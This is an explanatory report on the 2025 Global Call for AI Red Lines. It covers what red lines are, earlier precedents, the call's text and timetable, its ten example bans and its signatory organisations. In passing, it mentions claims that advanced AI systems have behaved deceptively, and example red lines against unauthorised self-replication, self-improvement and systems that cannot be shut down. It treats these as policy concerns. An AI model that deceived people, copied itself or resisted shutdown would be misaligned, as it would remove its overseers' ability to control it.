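# Civil-society support for international AI red lines, from British think tanks to the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance

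## What is an AI red line?

An AI red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) that the ban's supporters consider too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. One example is a ban on letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. In September 2025 a coalition of non-governmental groups published the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to reach a political agreement on such bans by the end of 2026. Its signatories include Demos, a British think tank, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI).

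The organisers' website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* (the call's French title), adds that red lines are limits that states agree on internationally. A single country or company can also set its own red line, so international agreement describes the campaign's aim better than the concept itself.

Social scoring shows how a red line differs from other kinds of rule. It means rating people on their conduct across many parts of life and treating them better or worse according to the rating. Under an ethical principle of fairness, a government that wanted to run such a scheme would be expected to keep bias out of the scores. A risk-management duty would require it to study the likely harms, reduce them and keep records. A moratorium would stop the scheme until, for example, parliament had approved safeguards. A red line would prohibit the scheme even if the scores were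 fair and the risks well documented.

Principles are flexible because they compete with one another. The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, warns of tensions between its values and principles and leaves them to be balanced case by case (UNESCO, 2021). A red line rules out that balancing, so a police force could not defend a prohibited scoring scheme by pointing to the crimes it had prevented.

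Red lines are harder to distinguish from risk management. *Drawing the Line* (2026), by the human-rights organisation Global Partners Digital, places them where no safeguard is sufficient because the harm is inherent in a system's purpose, whereas better design or oversight can reduce other harms. This test works well for social scoring but is much less useful for a general-purpose model that could help both a pharmacist and a poisoner, because a developer can always claim that the next safeguard will be enough. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, leading companies promised to set thresholds for risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", an exception that turns a prohibition back into a duty to manage risk.

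Diplomats use risk management and prohibition together. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Security Council to work toward a multilateral framework for AI risk management. In the same speech, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he repeated his call for negotiations on a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. He wants those weapons banned, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported from an AI safety summit in Barbados.

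Unlike a moratorium, a red line is in theory permanent, but a legal ban can be reversible. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Its *Explanatory Report* (2024) on the treaty recommends that states attach review procedures to any ban, so that they can reverse it if the risk falls far enough. A ban "under any circumstances" would then have no exceptions, but would apply only while it is in force.

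### Red lines on use and on behaviour

A red line on use restricts what people may do with an AI system. A ban on social scoring, for example, forbids that application, but the software that could produce the scores may remain legal, and a bank or hospital may use the same techniques. An inspector would therefore look mainly at institutions, checking what data an agency combines and what it does with the result.

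A red line on behaviour restricts what developers may build or release. The standard example is unauthorised self-replication, in which a system copies itself onto other computers without human approval. Operators may fail to switch off a system once it has spread to computers they don't know about. A post on an OECD website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, argues that developers should have to show before deployment that a system will not cross the line, even when a user instructs it to.

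The same post compares self-replication with "power-seeking", a system's tendency to increase its own influence. Power-seeking is very hard to define because it might include giving a persuasive answer or requesting more computing power for a harmless goal. Self-replication is easier to define and test because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

The Global Call's organisers give as an example of a red line a ban on systems "capable of" replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit authorisation. A ban on the capability would cover a system that could copy itself but never has, while a ban on the act would not apply until the system tried. Authorisation is also hard to define, because engineers routinely copy AI models onto new machines and increasingly let software agents manage those machines. If an agent with general permission to run a company's servers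 starts a second copy of itself, lawyers could disagree about whether a human authorised it. Negotiators would have to settle both points before anyone could test a system against the rule.

For some harms, a red line can restrict either how people use AI or how AI systems behave. In the OECD-hosted post's treatment of surveillance, a rule can forbid people to use AI for mass surveillance of public spaces, or it can require developers to build systems that refuse anyone's request to track their neighbours. The ban on use leaves the capability in place and relies on policing users. Built-in refusals also constrain users whom regulators never check, but only if the refusals withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them.

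### What can carry a red line

The same sentence forbidding social scoring would have very different consequences in an open letter than in a treaty. The table lists instruments roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Nobody; signatories put their reputations behind a request | Nobody |
| Company policy | The company that adopts it, which can usually rewrite it | The company's own management; courts or regulators only where a law or contract gives the promise force |
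| Political declaration | The governments that endorse it, politically but not in law | Nobody in law; other governments and the public can criticise a breach |
| UN General Assembly resolution | No state in law, on a subject such as AI; it recommends action to all members | Nobody in law; members can ask for reports and return to the subject |
| National law | People, companies and, where the law covers them, public bodies within the state's jurisdiction | Regulators, prosecutors and courts |
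| Treaty | The states that join it, once it is in force | Other parties, through whatever procedures the treaty creates; national authorities, where domestic law gives effect to it |

A General Assembly resolution and a political declaration have much the same legal force but differ in who backs them. Every UN member has a vote on a resolution, whereas a declaration represents only those who endorse it, who may be few. For example, French President Emmanuel Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders supported his Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX.

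The order of the last two rows depends on what one wants from a rule. National law is backed by courts and fines, but a developer may be able to avoid it by moving abroad. A treaty can prevent developers from avoiding the rules by moving between member countries, but it seldom provides a court that can punish violations, and in practice it relies on national law to reach companies. The Global Call's organisers accept this and propose combining the two. A treaty would harmonise the rules, national regulators would license and audit advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would verify compliance.

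### What the earlier texts prohibit

Supporters of red lines often cite three texts as precedents that governments could build on. All three are real precedents, but each prohibits less than a reader of the campaign material might think.

The oldest is The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a set of twelve principles from a civil-society coalition concerned with privacy and digital rights. It has the standing of an open letter, and its early endorsers included 170 experts and 40 non-governmental organisations, according to MediaPost's *What The Universal Guidelines For AI Mean for Marketers*. Two of the principles are outright prohibitions. No institution may keep a secret profiling system, and no national government may maintain a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents. The second ban deliberately excludes private scoring because, as The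 Public Voice reasoned in an explanatory memorandum, competition and regulation might restrain a company's scores, while nothing would counterbalance a government's.

The Global Call's organisers cite the 2018 guidelines for a "termination principle" that would prohibit developing any system that humans cannot shut down immediately after losing control of it. The guidelines contain no such ban on development. They oblige an institution to terminate a system "if human control of the system is no longer possible", by which time the institution may be unable to do so. Prohibiting such systems at the design stage is a sensible fix, but it is a new proposal that the 2018 endorsers did not sign up to.

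UNESCO's Recommendation of November 2021, which governments adopted, says that AI systems "should not be used" for social scoring or mass surveillance, as IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) quoted at the time. UNESCO recommends that states apply the whole document "on a voluntary basis". The organisers describe the text more strongly, saying that all 193 member states adopted a text that "explicitly calls for prohibiting" these uses. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* went further and reported that the document "bans" them. IPS also pointed out that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for such surveillance.

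The figure of 193 also leaves out the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies. It is the size of UNESCO's membership, and UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) lists the United States as a non-member observer at the talks on the draft. The Recommendation is good evidence that governments with very different records will accept a sentence against social scoring when it isn't legally binding, but it doesn't show how many would accept a binding one.

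The summaries are least accurate about the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is a treaty. It bans no use of AI by name and contains no moratorium, although the OECD-hosted post credits it with "a moratorium" on AI that is incompatible with human rights. Article 16(4) requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe confirms in its explanatory report that each state decides for itself what is incompatible and whether to respond with a ban or something milder. A government could examine social scoring, judge it compatible and still satisfy that paragraph, although its other human-rights obligations would continue to apply.

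Article 3 narrows the treaty further by excluding national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and by letting states exempt activities that protect their national security. The research exclusion matters for red lines on behaviour because a ban on building self-replicating systems, for example, would have to take effect during development.

The convention does not yet bind its signatories, although the organisers' summary implies that it does. Signing a treaty obliges a state not to defeat its purpose, but the full duties begin only after ratification. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) ("Easy to sign, harder to keep") explained this distinction to Hungarian readers. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe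 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including Britain and the United States, and one ratification, by the European Union. China has not signed. A state that took no part in the drafting can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every party consents to inviting it.

If the convention enters into force, it would gain a conference of the parties, which Portfolio describes as neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. Domestic bodies would enforce the convention. The EU, for example, declared on ratifying that it will apply the convention to private companies through its own AI Act.

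### The organisations behind the campaign

The Global Call's organisers describe it as led by civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business, such as charities, campaign groups and professional bodies. A think tank researches public policy and tries to influence it. An AI safety institute tests advanced AI systems or studies their risks, usually with government backing, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the government. Experts from different countries also meet in track-two dialogues, where they discuss matters of state without speaking for their governments. Official diplomacy is called track one.

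The list of signatory organisations mixes these categories. It includes Demos and the campaign group PauseAI, but also the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, and companies such as the Chinese model developer Z.ai and London's Conjecture.

The term "civil society" assumes that organisations can be clearly separated from the state, which is often difficult in China. Non-profit organisations there generally have to register with the authorities, and many need a government body as sponsor. Leading universities and research institutes are public institutions with Communist Party committees inside them. An institute can do a think tank's research, receive public money and advise ministries all at once, and this is considered normal in Beijing. The distinction can be unclear in Britain too, where think tanks may take commissions from government departments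 and companies. But a British group that attacks government policy ordinarily risks losing a contract rather than its permission to operate.

Labels can therefore mislead in both directions. A foreign reader may take a Chinese institute's signature for independent criticism of the authorities or for the authorities' own position, but the institute's name is not evidence of either. Track-two talks have the same problem. A professor at a state university may have cleared a joint statement with officials beforehand or may have told them nothing, and the foreign participants can seldom find out which. Readers can learn more by asking who founded an organisation, who funds it and appoints its head, and whether it has ever publicly opposed its own government.

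## What did the Global Call for AI Red Lines ask governments to do?

The Global Call asks governments to reach an enforceable agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, but it doesn't specify what those lines should be. In an FAQ on the campaign's website, the organisers add examples, a diplomatic timetable and the outline of a later treaty, though they caution that these answers may not reflect every signatory's views.

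### The launch and the organisers

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call on 22 September 2025 at a UN meeting in New York for the organisation's 80th anniversary. The organisers' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), advertised a presentation at UN headquarters three days later.

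The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit that does technical research and advises policymakers, started the project. It worked with The Future Society, a non-profit that advises American, European and other policymakers on AI, and with the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. The work took seven months. In the comments under *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, the launch post on the online forum LessWrong, an organiser recalled that some colleagues had hoped to finish within ten days of the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

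By July 2026 the website listed only CeSIA and The Future Society as managers of the campaign, though it still listed the Berkeley centre's executive director as an organiser. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), published that August, still listed all three organisations as co-leaders.

### The text, clause by clause

The text of the Global Call for AI Red Lines is fewer than 200 words long. The organisers did not change it between February and July 2026, though they kept adding to the FAQ.

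The Call opens with a list of risks: engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of individuals including children, threats to national and international security, mass unemployment and systematic human-rights violations. The signatories claim that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively, that developers are nonetheless giving such systems more autonomy, and that people will find it harder to keep meaningful control in the coming years. Prohibitions could not deal with every risk on the list. None of the organisers' example red lines addresses mass unemployment, for instance, and it's hard to think of a single use or behaviour whose ban would prevent it.

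Human extinction is missing from the list, which disappointed some readers on LessWrong. An organiser replied there that the team left it out deliberately because the word would have kept most of the former heads of state and most organisations from signing. The team chose loss of human control instead because it considers this the precursor to most of the worst outcomes, and policymakers had found it more concrete. Some signatories still found the wording too strong. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that he couldn't fully endorse the word "soon" in the sentence about AI surpassing human capabilities, but signed because "we have let too much slide" (Marcus, in *AI red lines*).

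The central demand is for "clear and verifiable" red lines. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's website that promotes the campaign, describes how to make a line clear. Experts and regulators first mark out conduct that is definitely acceptable and conduct that is definitely not. They then work through individual cases in the grey area between the two until little doubt remains. A LessWrong reader objected that the Biological Weapons Convention, which the organisers cite as a success, had no verification measures and that the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme after signing. An organiser replied that the team had included verification and enforcement in the text because of this history.

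The signatories next ask that red lines "build upon and enforce" existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments. Enforcing a voluntary commitment means making it compulsory, which would change a great deal for AI companies. The organisers point out in the launch post that, despite the Seoul promises, nothing stops a company from setting its risk threshold too high or setting none, and that careful companies lose ground to careless ones as a result. They would harmonise and strengthen the thresholds in existing company policies across the industry. OpenAI, for example, has promised to halt development of a model with critical cyber-attack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards.

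Finally, the signatories want the red lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers justify the date by the speed of AI development. In the Call's FAQ, they cite a forecasting exercise, reported by Google DeepMind in 2024, in which experts thought AI systems might be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. They also note that in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI rated the biological-misuse risk of their newest models as medium and high respectively. If those assessments are right, they are good reasons for governments to hurry, but they don't tell us whether diplomats can negotiate anything enforceable in fifteen months.

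### A political agreement first, a treaty later

The English text doesn't specify what kind of agreement the signatories want. The French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, calls for an "accord politique international", an international political agreement, and the OECD-hosted post uses the same phrase in English. The timetable in the FAQ also fits this reading, because states would start negotiating a binding treaty at the end of 2026 and the treaty itself would come well after the deadline.

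Many journalists nevertheless described the demand as binding. PBS's *Watch live day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025) said the group wanted governments to sign "an internationally binding agreement". Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, suggested that the demand for binding rules set the Global Call apart from earlier open letters that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Elon Musk had signed. Yet Jackson also wrote that treaty negotiations would come "eventually". Armangau (2025), in *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*, likewise began with "binding international rules" but ended with the hope that treaty talks could start by the end of 2026. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) was more accurate in calling the document a petition for consensus.

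The organisers are partly responsible for the confusion. In their press release, they warned of growing dangers "without binding international rules", and at least one supporter understood the call as a demand for such rules. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’* announced that the Nigerian group was joining a call for "a binding international agreement".

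The text also asks for more than the timetable does. It calls for working prohibitions with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, but states could meet the timetable by putting forward a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations, which could not enforce anything. A political agreement could have some force if each government promised to apply the lines through its own laws, but the organisers describe national legislation as following from the treaty. A government that had helped to open treaty talks in December 2026 could therefore fairly say that it had followed the campaign's plan, even though it had not met the headline demand.

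### The example red lines

The organisers give ten examples in the FAQ, six on how people use AI and four on how AI systems behave.

| Kind | Example | What the ban would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Nuclear command | Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons or make critical command decisions |
| Use | Lethal autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability |
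| Use | Mass surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance with AI |
| Use | Human impersonation | Systems that deceive people into believing they are dealing with a human |
| Use | Children's safety | Generating child sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative interactions with minors |
| Use | Superhuman persuasion | Systems that out-persuade human experts and serve to manipulate large populations |
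| Behaviour | Cyber-attack | Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help people to develop such weapons |
| Behaviour | Self-replication | Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation |
| Behaviour | Termination | Developing systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of them |

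The examples on children and persuasion seem to be later additions. AFP's launch-day report, *Scientists urge global AI red lines as leaders gather at UN*, mentions neither. *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview published by CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil-society groups, covers the other eight examples but not these two.

Some of the examples are close to usable rules, while others are far from it. The nuclear example is short, and according to the organisers, the United States and China already accept the principle. The cyber example is much more technical and would cover, among other things, systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Whether a system crosses that line depends partly on how quickly defenders work, so the same software might be illegal one year and legal the next. The example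 on children goes beyond prohibition because it also calls for risk-management duties, namely impact assessments before release and monitoring afterwards.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes the Global Call as built around categories of capability, meaning that a developer would have to show before release that a model lacks a given dangerous ability. This description fits the four behavioural examples fairly well but fits the bans on nuclear delegation and social scoring poorly, since an institution could break either ban with ordinary software.

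The organisers say that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and that scientists and diplomats must define them through dialogue. They also want specialists in each field to draft proposals, and cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which reported in March 2026 on how people might misuse AI in connection with chemical weapons.

Leaving the list open also made it easier to recruit signatories, much as leaving out the word "extinction" did. A former head of state worried about nuclear weapons could sign beside a campaigner worried about police cameras without either having to accept the other's priorities. In launch-day remarks that appear in holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025), CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, argued that countries that can't yet agree on what they want from AI should at least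 agree on what it must never do.

### The treaty and the route to it

The organisers are more definite about the shape of an eventual treaty than about its contents. They want it to rest on three pillars:

- a clear list of prohibitions
- robust verification mechanisms that auditors can examine
- an independent body, set up by the member states, to oversee implementation

They suggest that the existing International Network of AI Safety and Security Institutes could help with the technical checking.

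To get there, they proposed several parallel steps. A group of willing countries would promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies including China, India and Brazil. The UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on which lines are technically clear and verifiable. At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, states would endorse an initial set, turning the companies' Seoul pledges into shared thresholds that governments could write into regulation and public purchasing. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due in Geneva in July 2026, would then consult scientists, companies and civil society and record clear and verifiable lines in an outcome document. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would take up a resolution welcoming those lines and inviting negotiations, or ministers from willing states would launch treaty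 talks themselves.

The ministerial option matters because it can go ahead without every major power. The General Assembly can also act without all of them, since it decides by vote. But neither a resolution that the leading AI countries opposed nor a treaty they refused to join would do much to restrain their companies.

Oddly, states were to endorse initial red lines in India five months before the Geneva consultation that would define them. The organisers may have expected states to begin with lines that few governments would dispute and leave the harder ones until July, but they don't say so. The schedule also left the scientific panel very little time. Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, both signatories, were co-chairing the panel by the time the dialogue met in July, according to UN Geneva's *AI Governance* (2026). As co-chairs, they have no power to write red lines on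 behalf of states.

### Does a call without lines commit anyone?

On launch day, Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* criticised the organisers for leaving the difficult part, choosing the lines, to governments with competing motives. The United States had accepted human control of nuclear weapons under President Biden, but officials in the Trump administration were reportedly annoyed with AI companies that would not let the government use their tools for domestic surveillance. Both positions are compatible with supporting "red lines" in general. A government could praise the Global Call without changing its behaviour by agreeing to ban something it never planned to do.

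Part of this criticism is mistaken, because no open letter commits a government to anything, however precise its wording. More precise wording would, however, have given the public a way to tell when a government had refused. The text does provide one crude test, since anyone will be able to check on 1 January 2027 whether an international agreement exists. It provides no test of whether that agreement is any good, beyond the requirement that the red lines be verifiable and enforced.

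The organisers say that scientists and diplomats must define the lines. This is convincing about who should decide, because governments would have to follow the bans and pay for the inspections, and they would probably resent a finished list from three research and advocacy groups. It is less convincing about what scientists can settle, since they can test whether a system copies itself to another computer but have no special authority on how much surveillance a society should tolerate.

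Technical experts also disagree once a red line becomes concrete. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found participants divided over red lines on AI systems that carry out AI research. One argued that the more concrete such a line becomes, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway self-improvement that people fear. Another worried that governments would draw lines too early and hold back useful work.

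Commenters on the LessWrong launch post ran into the same difficulty. One reader asked whether the self-replication example would outlaw evolutionary algorithms, which copy and vary candidate solutions inside a program. Another answered that this is nothing like software spreading itself across the internet. That distinction is sensible, but it isn't in the example, so a negotiator would have to add it. When a reader asked why no example mentioned superintelligence, an organiser replied that the line on self-improvement covers its precursors. The reader pointed out that AI companies already use AI to write code and evaluate models, and that a person who approves the results without checking them might satisfy a rule requiring human authorisation.

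A year after the launch, little of this had been settled. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a technical workshop, still classed red lines as an "emerging area". That month the UN's human-rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking governments to agree on red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). The 22 political leaders who backed a separate statement on frontier AI left its capability thresholds for later negotiation (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

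The organisers' answer therefore explains why the call had no list of red lines in September 2025 much better than it explains why the FAQ still endorsed none in July 2026, with less than half a year left. They could have published a full draft of one prohibition, with definitions and a way to check compliance, and left the rest open. A draft on nuclear command, the natural candidate, would have given governments something definite to accept or refuse, and would probably have lost the campaign few signatures.

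## Which organisations signed, and what does a signature commit them to?

One hundred organisations had signed the Global Call by late July 2026, including think tanks, digital-rights groups, Chinese research institutes and a marketing agency. Signing creates no legal duty, and the organisers don't ask signatories to change how they work.

### How the totals grew

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines claimed the support of more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations in their launch press release. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's website, and *Global Call for Red Lines*, an announcement by the signatory AI Safety Türkiye, both give the number of organisations as "more than 50". The organisers don't explain the gap. Signatures may still have been arriving when these texts were written. Another guess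 is that the 70 included the 20 partner organisations mentioned in the press release, which would leave about 50 others.

By July 2026 the organisers' totals had risen to more than 300 people and 90 organisations. The second figure is low, because the website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines lists 100 organisations in 101 entries, with the Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication appearing twice. The first 63 entries are in nearly alphabetical order and the last 38 are not, so the organisers probably published an initial batch together and added later signatories at the end. The Bangladeshi network is in both parts, which suggests that it filled in the form twice.

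### Who is on the list

The organisers don't give a country or type for any organisation. The counts by type below are therefore judgements based on each organisation's name and, for well-known organisations, their work. The counts by place cover only the 22 organisations whose names indicate a place.

| Counted by | Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | AI safety group | 20 | Center for AI Safety, PauseAI |
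| Type | Rights, democracy, media or peace group | 13 | Paradigm Initiative, Manushya Foundation |
| Type | Company | 13 | Z.ai, Conjecture |
| Type | Think tank or policy group | 11 | Demos, Digital Futures Lab |
| Type | Research institute | 10 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Taiwan AI Labs |
| Type | Student group | 2 | AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech |
| Type | Other or unclear | 31 | World Usability Day, Data Literacy Association |
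| Place in name | Asia, without Türkiye | 8 | AI Safety Vietnam |
| Place in name | Europe | 6 | Effective Altruism Sweden |
| Place in name | North America | 4 | AI Governance and Safety Canada |
| Place in name | Africa | 2 | Gambia Participates |
| Place in name | Türkiye or New Zealand | 2 | Peace Movement Aotearoa |
| Place in name | None | 78 | Demos |

Several organisations could go in a different row. The Safe AI Fund is listed with the AI safety groups because of its name, but it might equally be a company. LAPIN, a Brazilian internet-policy group, is listed with the think tanks but could also count as a digital-rights group. Beijing-AISI is listed with the research institutes, but that category doesn't show how close it is to the Chinese state. American and British organisations seldom put their country in their names, so the counts by place are minimums and don't show that Asia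 supplied the most signatories.

Eighteen of the 20 AI safety groups are among the first 63 names on the list, while 8 of the 13 companies are among the last 38. If the names are listed in order of signing, the campaign seems to have started with people already worried about advanced AI and later attracted consultancies, software firms and various non-profits.

Even the early signatories vary widely. Paradigm Initiative campaigns for digital rights in Africa, and Digital Futures Lab studies technology and society in India. PauseAI wants to halt development of the most powerful systems. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It nevertheless signed a text whose drafters had deliberately left out the word "extinction".

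Taiwan AI Labs is on the same list as two Beijing institutes, the Shanghai AI Research Institute, and Z.ai. Taiwanese and mainland organisations rarely appear together in official diplomacy, because China claims Taiwan and opposes its membership of international bodies. An open letter avoids this problem because it has no seats, flags or votes. Each organisation signed separately through the organisers' form, so the list is not evidence that the Taiwanese and mainland signatories have discussed red lines with each other.

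### Reasons that signatories gave

AI Safety Türkiye argued that binding red lines are the most urgent and feasible way to prevent dangerous uses of AI, and cited the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons as proof that states can cooperate on global risks. It rejected a general halt to AI development because it wants people to enjoy the benefits. The Global Call neither proposes a halt nor rules one out, so PauseAI could also sign it, as a first step towards one.

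Individual signatories made other points in comments for the Global Call for AI Red Lines press release. Yoshua Bengio said countries must work together because of the risks from the race to build ever more capable and autonomous systems. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that people usually learn to handle powerful technologies by making mistakes, but may not get that chance with one that can make its own decisions and escape their control. Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), appealed to a "vital common interest" in preventing irreversible damage.

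Bengio's argument supports making the rules international, since a country that restrains only its own developers may fall behind. Harari's supports banning some systems before they have hurt anyone. Neither argument helps much in deciding what to ban. For example, a signatory who accepts Harari's argument about loss of control may have no view on social scoring.

### Who is missing

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta have not signed as companies. Z.ai is the main exception among developers of large general-purpose models, and it would be subject to the bans it is asking governments to agree on.

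*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four of the absent companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, joined the French president's declaration in November 2026 and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. The promise to be able to switch systems off resembles the Global Call's example on termination. The companies may therefore object less to the idea than to a rule enforced by outsiders, though their absence from a list can't establish that.

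No government AI safety institute has signed either, unless Beijing-AISI counts as one. This is unsurprising, because if UK AISI signed, for example, it would be petitioning its own ministers.

Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Access Now, three of the best-known groups working on technology and human rights, are not on the list of signatory organisations. Reporters Without Borders is also missing, although its director general signed as an individual. The Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of digital-rights groups, is not listed either, but it published a separate appeal on military AI, *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, in June 2026.

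AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that isn't on the list, explained its doubts about global agreements in response to the statement on frontier AI that political leaders issued in September 2026, not to the Global Call. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* ("Heads of state demand strict control of advanced AI"), the group's director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that society is losing control of the companies rather than of the technology. He said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and hold developers liable. The objection also applies to the Global Call, since its organisers expect a treaty only after the 2026 deadline. It is weaker where developers are based in countries that neither the EU nor the United States can reach.

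Trade unions and churches are missing as well. The lack of unions is awkward for a text that warns of mass unemployment. Unions and religious groups do take an interest in AI. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, for example, all support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI.

An organisation may be missing from the list simply because it never received an invitation or its board was slow to approve the text. Some supporters are also missing from the July 2026 list. The Nigerian group Media Rights Agenda announced that it was joining the call but isn't listed. AI4NGO, which helps civil-society groups use AI, isn't listed either, although its data scientist Gabriel Wang promoted the campaign in an interview with CIVICUS.

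### Staff are not their employers

Several people at the absent companies signed as individuals. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder; Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind; Peter Norvig of Google; and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The organisers print each person's job title beside the name, which makes it easy to mistake a personal endorsement for a corporate one.

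Employers and their staff can want different things. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* noted at the launch that OpenAI, Meta and Google had all resisted government attempts to manage them but had accepted looser voluntary commitments. It also cited research that found companies keep such promises only about 52% of the time.

An employee's signature does not seem to commit the company, since staff have also had to lobby their own employers. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to remove limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter urging their companies to keep to the same limits, according to the FAQ in *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*.

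Pachocki's signature is still good evidence that concern about these risks reaches the senior ranks of OpenAI, because a chief scientist knows what his company is building and risks some friction at work by calling for outside limits on it. But governments cannot infer from it what OpenAI would accept in a law.

A non-profit leader's signature on the Global Call does not mean that the organisation signed. The Center for AI Safety, Encode and Paradigm Initiative signed as organisations, and their heads also signed as individuals. The president of the Future of Life Institute and the executive director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy signed, but their organisations did not. Both organisations back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, so they don't have a general rule against joining such texts.

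### What a signature means

A person or organisation "of significant standing or achievement" can sign the Global Call for AI Red Lines by filling in a form on its website. The organisers review every submission before publishing it and send a confirmation email to verify it, which can take up to 48 hours. They don't define "significant standing" or publicly ask for proof that an organisation's board or members agreed, so a signature may reflect a long internal debate or a quick decision by one director.

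Signing creates hardly any obligations. The text is addressed to governments, and a signatory endorses its warning and its demand for an agreement by the end of 2026. Signatories don't promise to give money, campaign or change their own conduct. A company that signs doesn't agree to observe any red line, and a think tank may still oppose a particular ban that a government proposes. Signatories haven't accepted the ten examples in the FAQ either, since the organisers endorse none of them.

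The signatories could hardly have accepted specific lines when the drafters had not. Segerie, CeSIA's director, recalled that the core team was too unsure about the wording to include any, and that he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. He believed that naming a specific line in the statement would probably have ended the project. When a critic on LessWrong accused the campaign of conflating different demands, Segerie replied that the FAQ made clear what people were signing up for. He has a point about the general aim, which is hard to misread, but the FAQ doesn't endorse any specific lines, so it can't show which ones the signatories accepted.

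Signing does put an organisation's reputation at risk if it later acts against the call. If Z.ai released a model that could copy itself without permission, journalists could embarrass the company by quoting the Global Call. Z.ai could answer that it had asked for an international rule and that governments never wrote one. A campaign group takes on more by signing, because its members and funders may expect it to keep pressing the issue.

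### What numbers and fame prove

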